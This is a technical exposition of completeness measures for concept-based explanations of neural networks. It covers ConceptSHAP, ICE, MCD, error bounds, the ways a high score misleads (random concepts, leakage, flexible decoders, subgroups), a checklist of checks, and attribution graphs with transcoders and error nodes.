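Efficiency in this form requires the empty set to score 0. Otherwise the shares sum to the full score minus the empty set's score. The empty set's score is not 0 when chance differs from the accuracy of the best constant guess. In the earlier example with 90% of examples in one class, the empty set scored 0.89, so if the full set scored 1, only 0.11 would be left to divide among the concepts.

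Adding a concept can't lower the best possible score, so the shares can't be negative unless there are errors in training the decoders. The shares also capture joint effects that TCAV misses. In the exclusive-or model with ten switches, only the last switch added raises the score, from 0 to 1. Each switch comes last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a share of 0.1.

Copies of a concept split its credit. Suppose the set contains A, B and an exact copy of A. Either copy alone or both together score 0.6, and adding B raises the score to 0.9. Each copy gets a share of 0.267, and B gets 0.367. A ranked above B before the copy was added, but both copies now rank below B, although the set contains no new information. Yeh and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their animal concepts before computing the shares, but concepts that overlap less closely also split credit. A small share is therefore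 weak evidence that the model makes little use of a concept.

A concept's share for one class is calculated using that class's completeness score as the payoff. By additivity, the average of these class shares, weighted by class size, equals the concept's overall share. A class share can be negative, because the best decoder for all the classes together may lose accuracy on one of them.

Computing exact shares for the 53 animal concepts would require a score for every possible group of them, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the shares with KernelSHAP.

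### Four shares that miss their total

For the film-review network, the table lists each concept's share next to the change in the average prediction when Yeh and colleagues appended phrases near that concept to the test reviews.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Change in average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, direct condemnation | 0.280 | −0.413 |
| 2, milder negativity | 0.306 | −0.152 |
| 3, discussion of the film | 0.174 | +0.078 |
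| 4, praise | 0.141 | +0.162 |

Concept 2 has the largest share, although concept 1 changes the prediction far more. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may detect weakly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. The model's accuracy exceeds chance by 0.4, so concept 2's share of 0.306 corresponds to about 12 percentage points of accuracy. The share does not measure how much the concept changes the prediction for any particular review.

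The four shares sum to 0.901, but by efficiency they should sum to the reported completeness score, 0.97. Yeh and colleagues don't explain the difference, and state in their appendix only that they computed the shares with KernelSHAP's regression. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because KernelSHAP normally fixes the sum of the shares in advance.

The empty set may have scored 0.069, which would require the best constant guess to be right on 52.8% of the test reviews. Alternatively, the regression may have used a decoder from a different training run, or may not have required the concepts' scores to add up to the total. Four concepts form only 15 non-empty groups, so scoring each group directly, without the regression, would have been feasible.

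### Credits for one prediction

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, divide a single logit among concepts. Their method, ICE, splits an image network just before its last two steps, which average the activations over the image and take a weighted sum. ICE approximates the activations at each location as a sum of concept vectors with non-negative coefficients, which are the concept activations. It finds the vectors by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), and the approximation leaves a remainder. Since the last two steps are linear, the logit splits exactly into

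[sum over concepts of average concept activation × concept weight] + [contribution of the remainder] + bias.

A concept's weight is the inner product of its vector with the class weights. Suppose a layer has three channels, whose averages for one photograph are (3, 1, 2). The class weights are (2, −1, 1) and the bias is 0.3, so the logit is 6 − 1 + 2 + 0.3 = 7.3. The concept vectors are (1, 0, 1) for stripes and (0, 1, 0) for water. The closest fit to the averages has activations of 2.5 for stripes and 1 for water. This gives (2.5, 1, 2.5), leaving a remainder of (0.5, 0, −0.5).

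| Part | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.5 × 3 | 7.5 |
| Water | 1 × (−1) | −1 |
| Remainder | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Bias | | 0.3 |
| Total | | 7.3 |

Without the remainder, the credits and the bias sum to 6.8, the logit that the last two steps compute from the rebuilt activations. Concept credits listed without the remainder therefore explain a slightly different model. Zhang and colleagues report that using this approximate model as the classifier lowers accuracy by 2–5% with 30 or more concepts. They suggest using it in place of the original last layers where exact explanations matter, because the credits then explain the model in use.

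*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) makes the sum exact by counting the remainder as one more concept. In MCD a concept is a subspace, which can span several directions. MCD splits the activations into one component for each subspace and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. Each component's credit is its inner product with the class weights. In the example, the credits are 7.5, −1 and 0.5, which sum to the logit minus the bias.

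The split of a score among concept subspaces is unique only if no subspace overlaps with the span of the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that the subspaces are pairwise disjoint, which is too weak to guarantee this. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are pairwise disjoint, yet the activation (1, 1) can be written as the sum of the first two or as the third alone. With class weights of (2, 1), the three directions get credits of (2, 1, 0) in the first case and (0, 0, 3) in the second, and both sum to 3.

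They describe the completeness relation as a guarantee that the concepts relate to the model's actual reasoning, but it would hold equally for randomly chosen subspaces, because the extra component absorbs whatever the subspaces leave out. Their completeness score is more informative. It measures the share of the class weights' squared length that lies within the span of the concepts. In the example, the part of the weights perpendicular to both concepts has a squared length of 0.5 out of 6, so the score is 1 − 0.5/6 = 0.917.

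Vielhaben and colleagues analyzed a photograph of a police van using just enough concepts to reach a score of 0.5. The five concepts, including the van's livery and blue lights, all raised the logit, and the remainder, mostly background, lowered it. The credits summed exactly even though half of the weights' squared length lay outside the concepts.

### Attribution methods on concepts

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) generalises the calculation by treating the concept activations as the inputs of a smaller model, made up of the decoder followed by the network's last layers. An analyst can apply any feature-attribution method, such as occlusion or gradient × input, to this smaller model.

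In the example, the smaller model outputs 0.3 + 3 × stripes − 1 × water. Occlusion sets stripes to zero, which lowers the output from 6.8 to −0.7, so stripes get a credit of 7.5. Gradient × input gives the same credit, 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The gradient alone, which TCAV uses, is 3 for every photograph, even one without stripes.

Fel and colleagues prove that occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients rank concepts optimally in deletion and insertion tests when the network is split just before its final linear layer. These tests add and remove concepts within the reconstruction, so they can't measure what the reconstruction leaves out.

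### Linking reconstruction to both kinds of completeness

Kůr and colleagues measure that loss and relate it to both kinds of completeness. Write z for the activations of an input x, and G for the last layers, so that F(x) = G(z). The decoder turns the concept activations c into rebuilt activations ẑ. The baseline output b is the output when every concept activation is zero. The framework compares these quantities through five errors:

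| Error | Difference between | and |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | the activations z | the rebuilt activations ẑ |
| Fidelity error | the model's output F(x) | the output from the rebuilt activations, G(ẑ) |
| Model completeness error | F(x) | the best estimate of F(x) that any function can make from c |
| Additivity error | G(ẑ) | b plus the concept credits |
| Attribution error | F(x) | b plus the concept credits |

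Each error is the root mean square of the difference over a distribution of inputs.

Kůr and colleagues' bound on the model completeness error has two steps. The decoder followed by G is one of the functions that estimate F(x) from c, so the best such function does at least as well. The model completeness error is therefore no larger than the fidelity error. Now suppose G is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. Then, for every input, G(z) and G(ẑ) differ by at most L times the distance between z and ẑ. Squaring, averaging and taking roots preserves the inequality, which gives

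model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The bound on the attribution error comes from splitting the miss at each input into two parts:

F(x) − (b + credits) = [F(x) − G(ẑ)] + [G(ẑ) − (b + credits)].

The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error.

When the output is an affine function of the concept activations, the additivity error is zero, so the attribution error equals the fidelity error. In the example, the credits of 7.5 and −1 plus the baseline output of 0.3 add up to exactly 6.8, the output from the rebuilt activations. The fidelity error for this photograph alone is 7.3 − 6.8 = 0.5. L is the length of the class weights, √6 ≈ 2.45, and the remainder has a length of 0.71, so the bound is 2.45 × 0.71 ≈ 1.73, more than three times the actual error.

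If G or the decoder is not affine, the credits from occlusion and gradient × input may not add up to the output computed from the rebuilt activations. Kůr and colleagues bound this additivity error using M, a limit on how fast the gradient changes with the concept activations. For an input with concept activations c, the error is at most M times the squared length of c. For the model that multiplies two concept activations, M is 1, so the bound at (1, 1) is 2. Occlusion gives each concept a credit of 1 there, but the output is also 1, so the actual error is 1.

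Integrated gradients avoid this term. If the analyst integrates from zero concept activations to c, the credits sum to G(ẑ) − b by attribution completeness, no matter how strongly the function curves. The attribution error is then the fidelity error, apart from numerical error in the integral.

### What the bounds require

All five errors are averages, so they don't bound the error on any single input. For example, a fidelity error of 1 could mean that the logit is exact for 99 photographs and off by 10 for one. The guarantee also covers only the dataset or distribution the analyst averaged over.

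The model completeness error is especially hard to interpret on a finite dataset. Its definition allows any function of the concept activations, including a lookup table. If no two photographs have the same concept activations, the table can list the correct output for each one, and the error is 0. Even a single concept vector pointing in a random direction would usually give an error of 0 this way. A meaningful estimate therefore requires fitting the function on some inputs and testing it on others. The result depends on how well the function was fitted, just as the completeness score depends on how well its decoder was fitted.

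L is easy to compute when G is the final linear layer. For a deeper G, multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid value, but it can be far too large.

### How loose the bounds are

Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on ResNet-50, an image network, with 25,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three random seeds. They fitted the concepts on half the photographs and measured the errors on the other half. They used five methods, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts.

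The fidelity error was 25–27% of its bound, L times the reconstruction error, when the network was split just before the final layer. It was 9–11% when the split was one step earlier, before the network averages over the 49 image locations. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which every reconstruction error lies in the direction to which the output is most sensitive. The actual errors were spread over many directions, and errors at different locations partly cancelled in the average.

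The ratios barely changed with the method or the number of concepts, so in this network the reconstruction error predicts the fidelity error well. But the analyst can measure the fidelity error directly by running G on the rebuilt activations, so the bound is more useful for explaining why good reconstruction works than for estimating the error in practice.

Fitting other functions to recover the output reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with the decoder followed by G. A better function may exist, so this doesn't establish that the true model completeness error is close to the fidelity error.

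For the four methods with affine decoders, the credits added up almost exactly to the output from the rebuilt activations, with an additivity error below 0.00002, as the theory predicts. However, that output differed from the model's own, with a root-mean-square fidelity error of about 6 on the explained logits. Changing one logit by 6 while the others stay fixed multiplies or divides the odds of that class by about 400. Kůr and colleagues fitted at most 50 concepts to photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so methods such as ICE, which fit concepts to one class at a time, may do better.

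For the fifth method, which has a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was 250 to 700 times the actual error. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to this method, because the decoder contains ReLU units, so its gradient jumps at each kink and no finite M exists. Kůr and colleagues got a finite value by comparing gradients at a sample of nearby points. The measured additivity errors are still informative. With 50 concepts, occlusion missed the output from the rebuilt activations by more than 4 at both split points, while gradient × input missed by less than 0.1.

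People may not understand the concepts even if the reconstruction is good. Zhang and colleagues found that PCA preserved the model's predictions better than NMF or clustering. They then asked 157 people to match a highlighted part of a photograph to one of five concepts, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, participants were right 74% of the time for NMF concepts, 66% for clusters and 38% for PCA concepts. Fel and colleagues also found that PCA had the lowest reconstruction error, but its concepts changed the most when they refitted each method on different subsets of the data.

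## How a high completeness score can mislead

The completeness score measures how much of a network's accuracy remains when its last layers receive only the concept activations. Class information can reach those activations in ways unrelated to what the concepts stand for, and this also raises the score. An analyst who reports a score of 0.95 therefore has several such explanations for it to rule out.

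### Random directions

For a layer with d activations, any d linearly independent concept vectors form a complete set, and vectors drawn at random from a bell curve are linearly independent with probability 1. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how much a smaller number k loses. They take an output that is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with weights w, and match it as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the k random concept activations. The average squared error is at most

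λ × (1 − k/d) × |w|²,

where λ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most, and |w| is the length of w. The reason is geometric. The k random vectors span a random k-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a share k/d of the squared length of w. The decoder can reproduce that part of the output exactly and loses only the rest. Since the decoder here is linear, restricting an analyst to simple decoders doesn't remove the problem.

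Accuracy can recover much sooner than the bound suggests. Suppose a layer has 512 activations, and the activations of two equally common classes centre on points 10 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The single vector that joins the centres gives a score of almost exactly 1. A set of k random vectors preserves about 10√(k/512) units of the distance, which gives these typical results:

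| Random vectors | Accuracy | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At 128 vectors the bound still allows three quarters of the squared error, but hardly any predictions change.

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) classified bird photographs using short phrases. With 512 phrases, random strings of one to five English words did as well as attributes written by the language model GPT-3. With 64 phrases, accuracy with the random strings dropped sharply. Testing only with 512 phrases would have made the two lists look equally good.

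Srivastava and colleagues control for this with the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. They tested it on classifiers that predict concepts from an image and then the class from those concepts. The table compares accuracies when that number is 5. LF-CBM is an earlier method that trains on concepts proposed by a language model, VLG-CBM is their own method, and the random layer is untrained. CLIP is a network that matches images with text, and CUB is a set of photos of 200 bird species.

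| Dataset and network | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In the last row, the random layer beats the method with named concepts by 15 points. One likely reason is that the limit applies to each class separately, so with 200 classes and five concepts each, the classifier as a whole can draw on all 512 random vectors. Capping the number of concepts per class makes random concepts less useful but not useless, so a comparison with them is still necessary.

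Another check is to delete the most important concepts and measure how quickly accuracy falls. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) did this on a dataset with 100 classes and included a dummy model with random concepts. The dummy's accuracy fell slowly because class information is spread across the random directions, so the remaining ones compensate for those deleted. A slow fall suggests that concepts may be meaningless but doesn't prove it, since meaningful concepts can also overlap.

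A complete set of several hundred concepts is little help to a reader who sees only the top five. To test whether such a short list describes the classifier, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species and deleted the rest. This changed 49% of the predictions of LF-CBM, and 81% and 98% of those of two other methods. It changed only 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained with five concepts per class.

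As a control for a completeness score, the analyst repeats the whole procedure with random vectors in place of the concepts, keeping the layer, threshold, decoder and number of concepts the same, and averages the scores over several draws. Plotting both scores against the number of concepts shows where they separate, and the gap between them measures how much the choice of concepts contributed.

### Decoders that do the work themselves

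The decoder can be a large network. For VGG-16 with ten concepts, the two-layer decoder of Yeh and colleagues has about 12.8 million parameters. They train it to produce the right labels, so its output need not resemble the network's original activations. If the decoder can predict the class from the concept activations, it can output any activations that the last layers assign to that class. Keeping the last layers fixed therefore constrains the decoder less than it seems to.

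A flexible decoder can also use information that the concept activations carry only by accident. Suppose the activation for "stripes" equals 10 when stripes are present and 0 when they are absent, plus 1 if the input belongs to class A. Stripes and class are independent, so the four values 0, 1, 10 and 11 are equally common. Knowing only whether stripes are present gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a score of 0. A decoder that compares the activation with one threshold can reach an accuracy of 0.75, for a score of 0.5. A decoder with hidden units can learn that 1 and 11 mean class A, for a score of 1.

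The same difficulty arises with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy may mean that the activations represent the property clearly or only that the probe is good at learning. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to help distinguish these cases. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, train the same kind of probe to predict the labels, and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If a probe reaches 0.97 on parts of speech and 0.92 on the random labels, most of its accuracy may come from its own ability to learn. A smaller probe that reaches 0.95 and 0.70 gives better evidence about the network. In their experiments, linear probes generally showed a larger difference than probes with hidden layers.

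The control for a completeness score needs a target that recurs in new inputs, because no decoder can predict a label drawn at random for each photograph. An analyst could use a property that the concepts' names don't cover, such as the photograph's average brightness. If the decoder recovers brightness from the activations for "stripes" and "hooves", those activations carry information about more than the two named concepts. Reporting the score for decoders of increasing size, starting with a linear map, also helps. A score that is high only with the largest decoder suggests that the class information is present in a form that the network's last layers may not use.

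### Concepts that carry more than their names

Researchers have studied this accidental information most closely in concept bottleneck models. These networks predict a list of named concepts from the input, then predict the label from the concepts alone. Most of them represent each concept as a graded number, such as a probability of 0.83 that a bird has a striped wing. These numbers can carry information that helps predict the label but goes beyond the concepts themselves, which researchers call leakage.

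Margeloiu and colleagues first showed leakage in 2021, in models that learn the concepts and the label together. Such training encourages concept activations that carry any information useful for predicting the label. Later that year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs when the concept predictor is trained without the label. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a predictor that used those values could only guess. A predictor that used the graded activations reached 69% accuracy instead of the expected 50%. If the network being explained made no errors, this accuracy would give the two concepts a completeness score of (0.69 − 0.5)/(1 −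 0.5) = 0.38, even though neither occurs in the data.

This happens because the probability of "is a 4" depends on how far the digit lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and digits with different shapes lie at different distances. The activation for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

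Leakage can also make an incomplete set of concepts look complete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was the majority vote of three independent yes-or-no concepts, but they trained the model on only two of them. They then measured the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. This was 0.875 for a standard network given the true values of the two concepts. With graded activations it was 0.999, because training had pushed information about the missing concept into the activations for the other two. Neither adding a spare unit for the missing concept nor making the concept activations uncorrelated stopped the leakage.

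Rounding each concept to yes or no is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work, and it discards legitimate information, such as the model's uncertainty about an ambiguous image. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. Accuracy was high with graded concepts and fell to about 0.5 with rounded ones, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of rounded random concepts still captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Even after rounding, a decoder can learn the most common label for each combination of yes-or-no values.

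Recent papers measure leakage in several ways. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concept values, or 0 if the difference is negative. For the digits this gives 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The measure is easy to interpret but can miss leakage. If errors in predicting the concepts lower a model's accuracy by 10 points and leakage restores 8 of them, the result is 0. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then compares how well linear classifiers predict the label from the true and from the predicted values of the first few. Without leakage, the predicted values should never do better.

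Other measures use mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines a concept as leaking when its activation has more mutual information with the label than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this excess for four kinds of model, along with the excess mutual information between pairs of concepts.

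| Model | Surplus about the label | Surplus between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The values are higher for concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. This agrees with *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which warns that such embeddings tend to increase leakage. The energy-based model scores near zero only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a model can get a good leakage score even when its concepts play no part in the prediction.

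Leakage estimates also depend on the model that produces them. On artificial data with varying amounts of leakage, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) found that the estimates changed considerably with the number of concepts. Random forests often gave negative estimates that hardly changed with the true leakage. A network with one hidden layer also sometimes gave negative estimates on noisy data, which the paper attributes to the network's limited capacity. A weak estimator misses leakage and a strong decoder finds too much in the concepts because both measurements depend on the capacity of the model used.

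A newer remedy, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, restricts which concepts can influence one another and the label, and reports less leakage as a result. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) train each concept on its location in the image as well as its presence, and leave everything else to separate features. On face photographs, they rebuilt a network's activations from facial concepts alone. In three layers, the error was 1.40 to 1.47 times as large in the background as on the face, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 times for concept embeddings. The facial concepts therefore carried relatively less of the background, which is evidence of better localisation but doesn't directly measure leakage about a label.

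An analyst who has true concept labels can test for leakage by replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones. Correct concepts should help the label predictor, so a fall in accuracy suggests that it relied on other information in the predicted values. Without concept labels, the analyst can round the activations and recompute the completeness score. A large drop shows that the score depends on small differences in the activations. The analyst would then need to check whether those differences represent something meaningful, such as how striped an animal is.

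### Complete sets that misstate causes

Even without leakage, a concept can predict the model's output without influencing it. For example, if the striped animals in a dataset are exactly the hoofed ones, "stripes" predicts a hoof detector's output even if the detector ignores stripes. Finding out which concept the detector uses requires changing one while keeping the other fixed.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a dataset for doing this with text. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each rewrite changed one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept the rest the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter might become one that criticises both. This produced 15,089 texts, and five people labelled each one for its aspects and its overall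 rating from one to five stars.

The researchers then trained four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, to predict the rating. The effect of changing an aspect of a review is the difference between a model's outputs for the two versions. Changing food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. The increases were 1.42 and 0.98 for service, 1.27 and 0.93 for ambiance, and 0.75 and 0.72 for noise, so BERT gave service and ambiance more weight than people did.

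Together, the four aspects had a completeness score above 0.9 for every model. Abraham and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could predict the effects of the edits. One error measure compares only the direction of the predicted and actual changes in the output probabilities. It is 0 when the directions agree and 1 when they are unrelated. The table gives this error for the five-star task.

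| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Similar review | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

ConceptSHAP and TCAV did no better than random guesses. However, ConceptSHAP did beat random guesses on the size of the effects for all four models, but a simple baseline, the "similar review" method, beat it there too. This baseline finds another real review that appears to have the desired aspects and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for that one.

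The comparison is unfair to ConceptSHAP. Abraham and colleagues had to adapt it to explain single predictions, because the original method divides accuracy measured over a dataset among the concepts. They also gave the baseline and S-Learner the direction of each edit, such as negative to positive, but did not give it to ConceptSHAP or TCAV. INLP also lacked this information and still matched the best methods on BERT, although it failed on GPT-2.

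Abraham and colleagues trained the "food" vector to separate reviews that mention food, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. Whether a review mentions food is a poor guide to its rating, so the completeness score above 0.9 probably comes from information about sentiment that leaks into the graded activations. This would also explain why TCAV couldn't predict the direction of the effects, since a vector for "mentions food" doesn't point towards good food or bad food. Neither problem could be detected from the completeness score alone.

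### Concepts that people don't recognise

The completeness score doesn't depend on whether a person can tell what a concept stands for, because the decoder doesn't use names for the concepts. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often treat these features as concepts, and a good reconstruction preserves most of the model's predictions, so the features can score high even if people can't interpret them.

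Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared sparse autoencoder features with human labels. They used bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features that together are active on the photographs with that label and inactive on the others. Because larger dictionaries match more attributes by chance, the researchers subtracted the match that an untrained autoencoder achieves.

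Features can still match attributes by coincidence, for example when certain birds tend to appear against the same background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute. For example, an edit might turn a solid belly into a striped one. If the features for "striped" switch on in 40% of the pairs and off in 5%, the response to the added attribute is 0.35. If the features for "solid" switch off in 30% and on in 10%, the response to the removed attribute is −0.20. The score is the first response minus the second, or 0.55. Features unrelated to the edit should score about 0.

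Both measures separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations. Three measures from earlier work didn't do so consistently, and one of them, which checks whether similar inputs stay close together, gave untrained autoencoders higher scores than trained ones. In some designs, larger dictionaries matched the human labels better but responded less to the edits. On bird photographs, one design matched the labels best at 2,048 features, but its response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Every design matched the labels much less well than a linear classifier trained directly on the network's activations. The test is limited by its human labels, because a feature can be meaningful without corresponding to any attribute on the list.

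Tests on language models support the same conclusion. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two large evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using autoencoder features did no better on 113 tasks than classifiers using the model's own activations. Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods beat the autoencoder at detecting 500 concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that these results concern concepts people specify in advance, and that the features remain useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Someone still has to check that a new concept's description fits the inputs on which the feature is active.

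### Averages that hide a group

The completeness score is an average, so errors in a small group of inputs hardly affect it. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 medical scans as healthy or ill, with 5,000 of each, and is right on 90% of both. Of the ill patients, 200 were scanned on a portable machine. The network is right on 90% of these scans, but predictions from the concepts are right on only 50%, no better than guessing. On all other scans, predictions from the concepts are as accurate as the network's.

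| Scans | Accuracy from concepts | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.98 |
| The 5,000 ill patients | 0.884 | 0.96 |
| The 200 portable scans | 0.500 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues also define a score for each class, which would reveal a class that the concepts miss entirely, but not this group. An analyst who knows which scans came from the portable machine can score them separately. Otherwise, the analyst can look for what the inputs have in common when the network's prediction changes if it is given only the concepts. This requires no group labels and often takes little extra computation, because the score already requires both predictions. Results for very small groups are noisy. For 20 scans, an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07.

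### What the score is still good for

Yeh and colleagues paired the score with a regulariser that rewards readable concepts and with a user study, rather than proposing it as a complete test of an explanation. They also say that a high score from incoherent concepts may mean the network bases its decisions on something that is hard to explain to people. In that case the score is informative about the network, even though the concepts are a poor explanation.

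Leakage is defined relative to a concept's name, and the concepts that Yeh and colleagues learn have no names until someone looks at the nearest examples and names them. Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest using leakage to check the list of concepts. If graded concepts predict the label much better than yes-or-no ones, the list may be irrelevant to the task or need refinement, and a domain expert can help improve it.

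A low completeness score is more informative than a high one. Random directions, strong decoders, leakage and correlation between concepts all raise the score, so they can't explain a low one. Besides missing concepts, the main possible cause of a low score is a badly trained decoder, which can be tested with random vectors. Given as many random vectors as the layer has activations, and no thresholds or scaling, a well-trained decoder should score close to 1. If it does, and the named concepts still score low with the same training procedure, the concepts probably leave out something the network uses.

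### A checklist

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. If the score is low, test the decoder on enough random vectors to span the layer. If the decoder passes, revise the list of concepts before doing anything else.
2. Score random concept vectors over a range of set sizes, and compare the curve with that of the real concepts.
3. Repeat the scoring with a linear decoder, and train the original decoder on a control target that the concepts' names don't cover.
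4. Round the concept activations to yes or no and score them again. If true concept labels exist, substitute those as well.
5. Compute the score for each class and each known group, and examine the inputs on which the prediction changes.
6. Ask people who haven't seen the concepts' names to describe them, or compare the concepts with human labels.
7. Change one concept at a time in real inputs, and check that the model's output changes as the explanation predicts.

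## Completeness in attribution graphs of language models

The concept method MCD makes its credits add up exactly by counting whatever its concepts miss as one more concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues do something similar at every step of a language model's computation. Their method combines attribution completeness with a measure close to concept completeness.

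### Transcoders and error nodes

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP (feed-forward) layers, which process each token separately. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor units for an explanation.

A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so unlike a sparse autoencoder, it can replace the layer. Both have a large dictionary of features, many of which are interpretable, and only a few features are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research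 model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One way to test a transcoder is to run the model with the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers. With the largest transcoder, the research model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases.

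To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error node at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. With these nodes added, the replacement model's activations and logits on that prompt exactly match the original model's. An error node contributes to later nodes, but it has no inputs and cannot be interpreted.

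### An exact sum at every node

Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values on the prompt, the same step that restores conservation in relevance propagation. The input to each feature is then a linear function of everything before it.

They draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. The edge from node s to node t has the value

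A(s → t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

where the weight adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Error nodes and embeddings contribute in the same way. A feature's input, before its activation function applies a threshold, equals the sum of its incoming edges. The edges are therefore complete attributions, with zero activation for every source as the baseline.

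The sum would be exact even if the transcoder always output zero, because the error nodes would then contain the MLP layers' entire output. Measuring how much of the sum comes from error nodes is therefore more useful than checking whether the sum is exact.

Suppose a feature receives 3 and 1 from two earlier features and −1 from an error node. These edges sum to its input of 3, so the completeness gap is zero. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and divide each by their total, here 5. The shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so one fifth of the absolute input comes from the error node and is unexplained.

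Their paper also allows setting negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. The shares would then be 3/4, 1/4 and 0, and the same node would count as fully explained. The paper's pseudocode uses absolute values, which is safer because an error that lowers a feature's input is still an error.

### Two scores

A graph score must also reflect how much each node matters to the output. Ameisen and colleagues define the strength of a path as the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence as the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If the matrix A holds the shares, the influences are the entries of

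B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where the first term covers paths of one step, the second paths of two steps, and so on.

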